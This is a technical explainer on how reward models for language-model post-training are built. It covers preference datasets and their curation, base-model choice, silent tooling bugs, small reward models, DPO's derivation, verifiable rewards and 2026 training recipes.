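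### From GPT-4's labels to specialist annotators

Most open teams start from public data instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the general-purpose datasets into generations. In the first, from 2022 and 2023, crowd workers or volunteers compared answers from models that were weak by later standards. UltraFeedback, from October 2023, replaced the human annotators with GPT-4, which rated each answer. For each prompt, developers then paired the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

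GPT-4 made labels cheap, but it picked the right answer on only 86.0 per cent of RewardBench pairs. It also favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Collecting more labels from GPT-4 would average out its random mistakes but not this bias. OpenAI's terms can also restrict commercial use of these labels.

HelpSteer3-Preference returned to human annotators. Three to five people judged each of its 40,476 samples, for a total of at least 121,000 judgements, and its licence allows commercial use. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions took part. Judging science questions required a relevant degree, and judging code required experience as a software engineer. Annotators could search the web but not use language models. The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so the data may cover few of the mistakes that a model built in 2026 makes.

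Wang and colleagues report scores about 10 points higher than the best earlier reward models, which started from different models. The table shows how the results change when every reward model starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 80,000 pairs | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all of it | 78.5 | 68.9 |
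| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The full dataset has more than four times as many samples as HelpSteer2-Preference, but training on all of it raised the scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. Training on only part of it raised them more. The researchers used the same two benchmarks to identify the best parts, so the top scores are probably somewhat too high.

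The parts work better alone partly because they teach reward models to treat length differently. When both answers were short, the English and multilingual models each scored the correct one higher about 85 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the figure fell to 59.8 per cent for the English model but only to 78.3 per cent for the multilingual one. A reward model trained only on the code part did poorly on both benchmarks' coding questions, probably because the annotators were told to value comments and coding style, while the benchmarks count only correctness. In both cases, the reward models learned the preferences in their training labels.

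The multilingual reward model scored highest on the reward model benchmark but was the least effective of three for training. Wang and colleagues used each one to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, then tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, where the starting model scored 62.4. The English reward model raised this to 87.0 and an older NVIDIA reward model raised it to 80.7, but the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. The comparison isn't clean, because each policy trained on the prompts from its own reward model's data. The language model that judges Arena Hard may also favor long answers, as the English reward model does.

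### Curating forty million public pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to repair public data instead of buying more. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People labelled a small "gold" set under a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the gold set, and used the results to decide how many similar pairs to fetch from the public data. For each gold pair the model put in the wrong order, they fetched up to eight similar ones. For pairs in the right order, the number shrank as the model's confidence grew, to four at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.95. Several language models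 labelled the new pairs by vote, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The second stage used no people. The researchers trained another reward model on the human labels alone. They kept a public pair if its original label agreed with that model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models' vote. This filter will also discard some unusual but correct labels, much like the label smoothing of Zhu and colleagues.

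The results were far better than those of earlier open models. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.1 |
| Best earlier open model, INF-ORM | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
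| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

The result depended on curation as well as quantity. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to beat the reward model the researchers had started with, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs they had discarded and trained on those too. This raised the best average from 85.8 to 88.6, evidently because many of the public labels were reversed.

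Smaller experiments on the first round show which parts of the curation helped. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average, which could be chance. Showing the models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. Human labels helped most, but only when the annotators had guidance or tools. Starting from 71.0, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. Adding notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. The researchers used different pairs for each condition, which alone could change the average by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may be chance. The gain from the full protocol is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that even a person's unaided preference is a poor label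 for difficult answers.

All these models used the plain pairwise loss. Liu and colleagues also compared reward models that other teams had trained with modified losses from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and none beat the plain version on average. They caution that this comparison covers only one series of models. Still, better data raised scores by 16.7 points at the same size and with the same loss, which strongly suggests that the loss is not what holds open reward models back.

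Other teams can download the models, but that may not be enough. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from a different starting model than the policy barely improved it. Liu and colleagues list the release of the models among their contributions, but for the dataset they list only its collection and curation. A team that needs the same quality on its own starting model may have to repeat much of the work.

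### The choice of starting model

The two eight-billion-parameter models in the last table were trained on the same curated data with the same loss, yet the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 6.5 points higher than the one built on Qwen3. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of base model in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench started from Llama 3 models. The researchers trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same HelpSteer2 data, and tried ten learning rates for each.

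They sorted the models into three groups by size and compared each with the Llama model in its group. The best alternatives, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, scored between 3 and 14 per cent higher on RewardBench. Picking the best of a dozen or so models on the same test inflates the smaller gains, but the effect is too small to explain the larger ones. Llama leads in the Skywork results, so no family is best in general, and the ranking presumably depends on the data, the benchmark and the generation of the models.

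The differences appeared with both the pairwise loss and rating regression, so the pairwise loss doesn't cause them. Whatever the loss, a reward head can only use distinctions that the hidden states already contain or can be trained to contain with a few thousand pairs.

The researchers also looked for a way to choose a model without training 40 reward models, which took about 4,500 GPU-hours. Scores on many ordinary language-model benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward-model performance. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. But the top few models on any one benchmark often weren't the top few as reward models. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters identified more of the best reward models. A team can use it to draw up a shortlist, but still has to train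 the candidates.

The training stage the model is taken from also matters. Tülu 3's developers published a checkpoint after each stage, so Ahrabian and colleagues could train a reward model from each one.

| Starting point | RewardBench | Reasoning part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 72.9 | 79.1 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| After DPO as well | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 80.2 | 78.5 |

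SFT added more than 11 points, and each later stage reduced that gain. The last stage trained the model mainly on mathematics, so the drop in its reasoning score is surprising. Most of RewardBench's reasoning questions concern code, which may partly explain the drop. These results come from one family of models and one small dataset, but testing the SFT checkpoint first takes very little effort.

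### Faults that raise no error

Lambert reports in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that, in mid-2024, some of his acquaintances thought the open-source tools for RLHF at scale were largely broken. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the same year, gives specific examples. It began with a complaint from a RewardBench user. One public model agreed with the labels on 42.9, 47.6 and 48.0 per cent of pairs when the software processed one, two and three texts at a time, although batch size should make no difference. Lambert's team found several causes.

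- **The number of outputs.** Developers usually build reward models with a Hugging Face class made for classifiers, which returns one number per category. A reward model needs one output, but many public models had more, so it was unclear which number was the score.
- **The missing last token.** The class reads the score at a marker for the end of the text. When the software shortened long texts, it sometimes cut this marker off.
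- **Batches.** With DeBERTa, an older type of network, five copies of the same text in one batch got scores from −1.98 to −2.74. The software gave no warning.
- **Chat templates.** Each chat model expects its own markers around the user's and the assistant's turns. Some users applied the wrong ones.

Even correctly built models showed some variation, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently when the batch size changes. Lambert puts the resulting error at 1 to 3 per cent for most results, which is as large as many of the gains papers report for a new loss.

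He suspected that models with larger score gaps would be less affected by noise, since noise can reverse a pair only if it exceeds the gap. But in his own figures for 985 pairs, agreement varied across batch sizes about as much for a strong model with a mean gap of 2.6 (76.4 to 77.6 per cent) as for an older one with a mean gap of 0.8 (59.0 to 60.0 per cent). A model with a large mean gap can still have many pairs with tiny gaps, and only those pairs are at risk of being reversed.

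A model trained on ratings would have all of these faults too, but the pairwise loss can make them harder to notice. With the wrong template, the model in the complaint scored the chosen answers 0.93 lower on average and the rejected answers 1.00 lower. Nearly all of the shift cancelled in the subtraction, and agreement changed by about a point. A squared-error loss against fixed ratings would have risen sharply. A developer who tracks only agreement could miss the mistake until a later stage uses the absolute scores, for example to filter answers by a threshold.

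Library maintainers may have fixed some of these faults since 2024, but the settings behind them still need care. Lambert's textbook describes a classification class of this kind as the most common way to build a reward model. Its example code, which sets one output correctly, finds the last token of a text by counting the real tokens. This works if the filler tokens come after the text, but the 2024 post recommends putting them before it to avoid odd behaviour in the Hugging Face class. A team that did both would take the score from the wrong position. With 50 fillers in front of a 300-token text, position 300 holds the text's 250th token, so the last 50 tokens would not affect the score. Training would probably still seem to work, because the first 250 tokens usually contain some evidence of quality.

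### What a small reward model can do

A reward model scores every answer a policy writes, so its size affects how much compute each later step needs. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tested how small a reward model can be. She started from ModernBERT, a network that reads text in both directions and was trained to fill in missing words. She trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and in some runs updated only a small part of the weights. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

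| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 150 million parameters each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for everything, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The larger reasoning specialist slightly beat a model 175 times its size. But the specialists' overall score depends on someone having already sorted the questions by type, and the single model that handled all types did much worse.

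Pan's models also had an easier task than ordinary reward models. Each took both answers as input and filled in a missing word that named the better one, so it could compare them line by line. She also tried the more usual classification head, which did worse. Her models can't score a single answer, so a policy can't train on them in the ordinary way. Picking the best of 16 answers would take at least 15 comparisons, while a scalar reward model needs 16 scores and can reuse them.

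The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model is better evidence about the pairwise loss. It has 600 million parameters, scores single answers, and reached 85.2 on RewardBench. It was weaker at finer distinctions, scoring 54.8 on the hard pairs in RM-Bench and 34.0 on the Ties questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 86.5 and 81.2 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama version. A small model can therefore learn from the pairwise loss, but this one needed 26 million curated pairs, which offsets part of the saving in computation.

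The objective adds little computation. Training runs the network on two answers for each label, and scoring an answer afterwards takes one pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that a generative reward model needs more than 100 times as much computation for each judgement. Policy training, which comes later, takes most of a small team's computing resources. PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy for calculating the penalty, the reward model and the value model.

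### DPO: the same loss without a reward model

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the first two. Its derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy when a prompt has two possible answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + d/λ

Here p and q are the trained policy's and the starting model's probabilities of the better-scored answer, and λ is the penalty strength. Solving for the score gap d gives

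d = λ × [log(p/q) − log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

If a policy is the best one for some reward model, its own probabilities therefore reveal that model's score gap. The same holds for any two answers, however many others are possible. With π for the policy's probability of an answer and π₀ for the starting model's,

d = λ × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

Each term on the right acts as the score of one answer. The full derivation also adds an amount to each score that depends only on the prompt. This amount is impractical to compute because it involves a sum over every possible answer, but it cancels in the subtraction, as any constant for the prompt would. DPO is possible because the scores have no fixed zero, even though this causes problems elsewhere.

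DPO puts this d into the ordinary pairwise loss, −log σ(d), and trains the policy to minimize it. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one preference label changes the probabilities of all the tokens in both answers.

Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers start at −40 and −35, and λ is 0.1. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training moves them to −38 and −36, the gap is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.554. If it moves them to −42 and −50 instead, the gap is 0.1 × (−2 + 15) = 1.3 and the loss falls to 0.241. The second result has the lower loss, but the chosen answer has become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has judged.

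DPO also avoids generating new answers during training, and developers can compute the starting model's probabilities once in advance. But they have no separate reward model to test before it influences anything or to combine with other scores, and they can't change the penalty without training again from the preference data. The policy learns only from answers already in the dataset, so pairs from another model are a poor match here too. A team can also shrink a separate reward model's oversized scores before using them, whereas DPO's loss acts directly on the policy. On pairs with a single label, that loss keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero.

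People disagree about how much this lowers quality. People in industry told Lambert off the record that PPO beats DPO by well over 5 per cent. His group found a smaller difference when it tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. According to Interconnects, DPO on Anthropic's older preference data added 1.3 points to the SFT model's average score, switching to UltraFeedback added 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 1.2. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model did not reliably improve the score further. TRL offered seven variants of the DPO loss at the time, and Lambert observed that switching between them usually changed the results less than switching between popular datasets.

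### Rewards from a program

For some tasks, developers can train without preference labels. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The Tülu 3 paper of November 2024 named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward has a fixed zero and scale, and the program can check the policy's new outputs without new labels, so the data don't go out of date as preference pairs do.

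Programs can also produce preference pairs. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a model for one poem with the letter condition and one without it, then stores both under the full prompt and labels the one that follows the condition as preferred. Such pairs cost almost nothing and can be used to train a reward model or run DPO.

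A program can check whether a goldfish poem's first letters follow the rule, but it can't determine which of two poems that follow it is better. Using programs to assign rewards reduces the number of tasks that need a reward model, but it doesn't make reward models easier to train.

### Reward models in the recipes of 2026

In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast from Interconnects, Lambert and Timbers discuss how recent models were trained after pretraining. Both had worked on Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Much of what they say is informed impression, and companies choose what to disclose, but the shift away from reward models is clear. Lambert says reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

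Reward models began to play a smaller role in 2024. Llama 3 used its reward model only to filter sampled answers, then trained on the answers it kept with SFT and DPO for six rounds. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 centred its training on large-scale reinforcement learning with checkable problems. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, code and web search, then merge them into a general model. The general model writes an answer, the specialist for that field gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the general model's probabilities towards the specialist's. MiMo Flash V2 introduced this method in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra used it with more than ten specialists. Unlike a preference label, the method provides a target at every token, but each specialist still needs its own training and rewards.

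Timbers says that DPO has largely disappeared from these leading recipes and that most labs now bring preferences into the reward during reinforcement learning, though Olmo 3 kept DPO. Lambert hypothesizes that DPO helps most when a team's SFT data come from other models, as most of Olmo 3's did from Qwen and DeepSeek. He thinks such data leave minor flaws that DPO can correct, and that labs producing their own data have fewer of them. He still recommends DPO to teams building a recipe from scratch with limited compute.

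Olmo 3's developers also avoided paying annotators. They took the chosen answers from a larger model and the rejected ones from a smaller model of the same family, assuming the larger one usually writes better. No person or language model has to judge the pair. The label will sometimes be wrong, and a model trained on these pairs learns whatever distinguishes the two models' answers, including style.

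Smaller organisations also choose simpler recipes because they have fewer people. Lambert says Olmo 3's three stages of SFT, DPO and RLVR partly reflected what Ai2 could organise, since merging many specialist models requires many teams working in parallel.

Fashion may explain some of the move away from learned rewards. Timbers points to Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers ran three rounds of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and another on software engineering, then finished with a traditional RLHF stage. He describes the gains from that last stage as "pretty massive", and doubts that all the labs that dropped it ran careful comparisons first.
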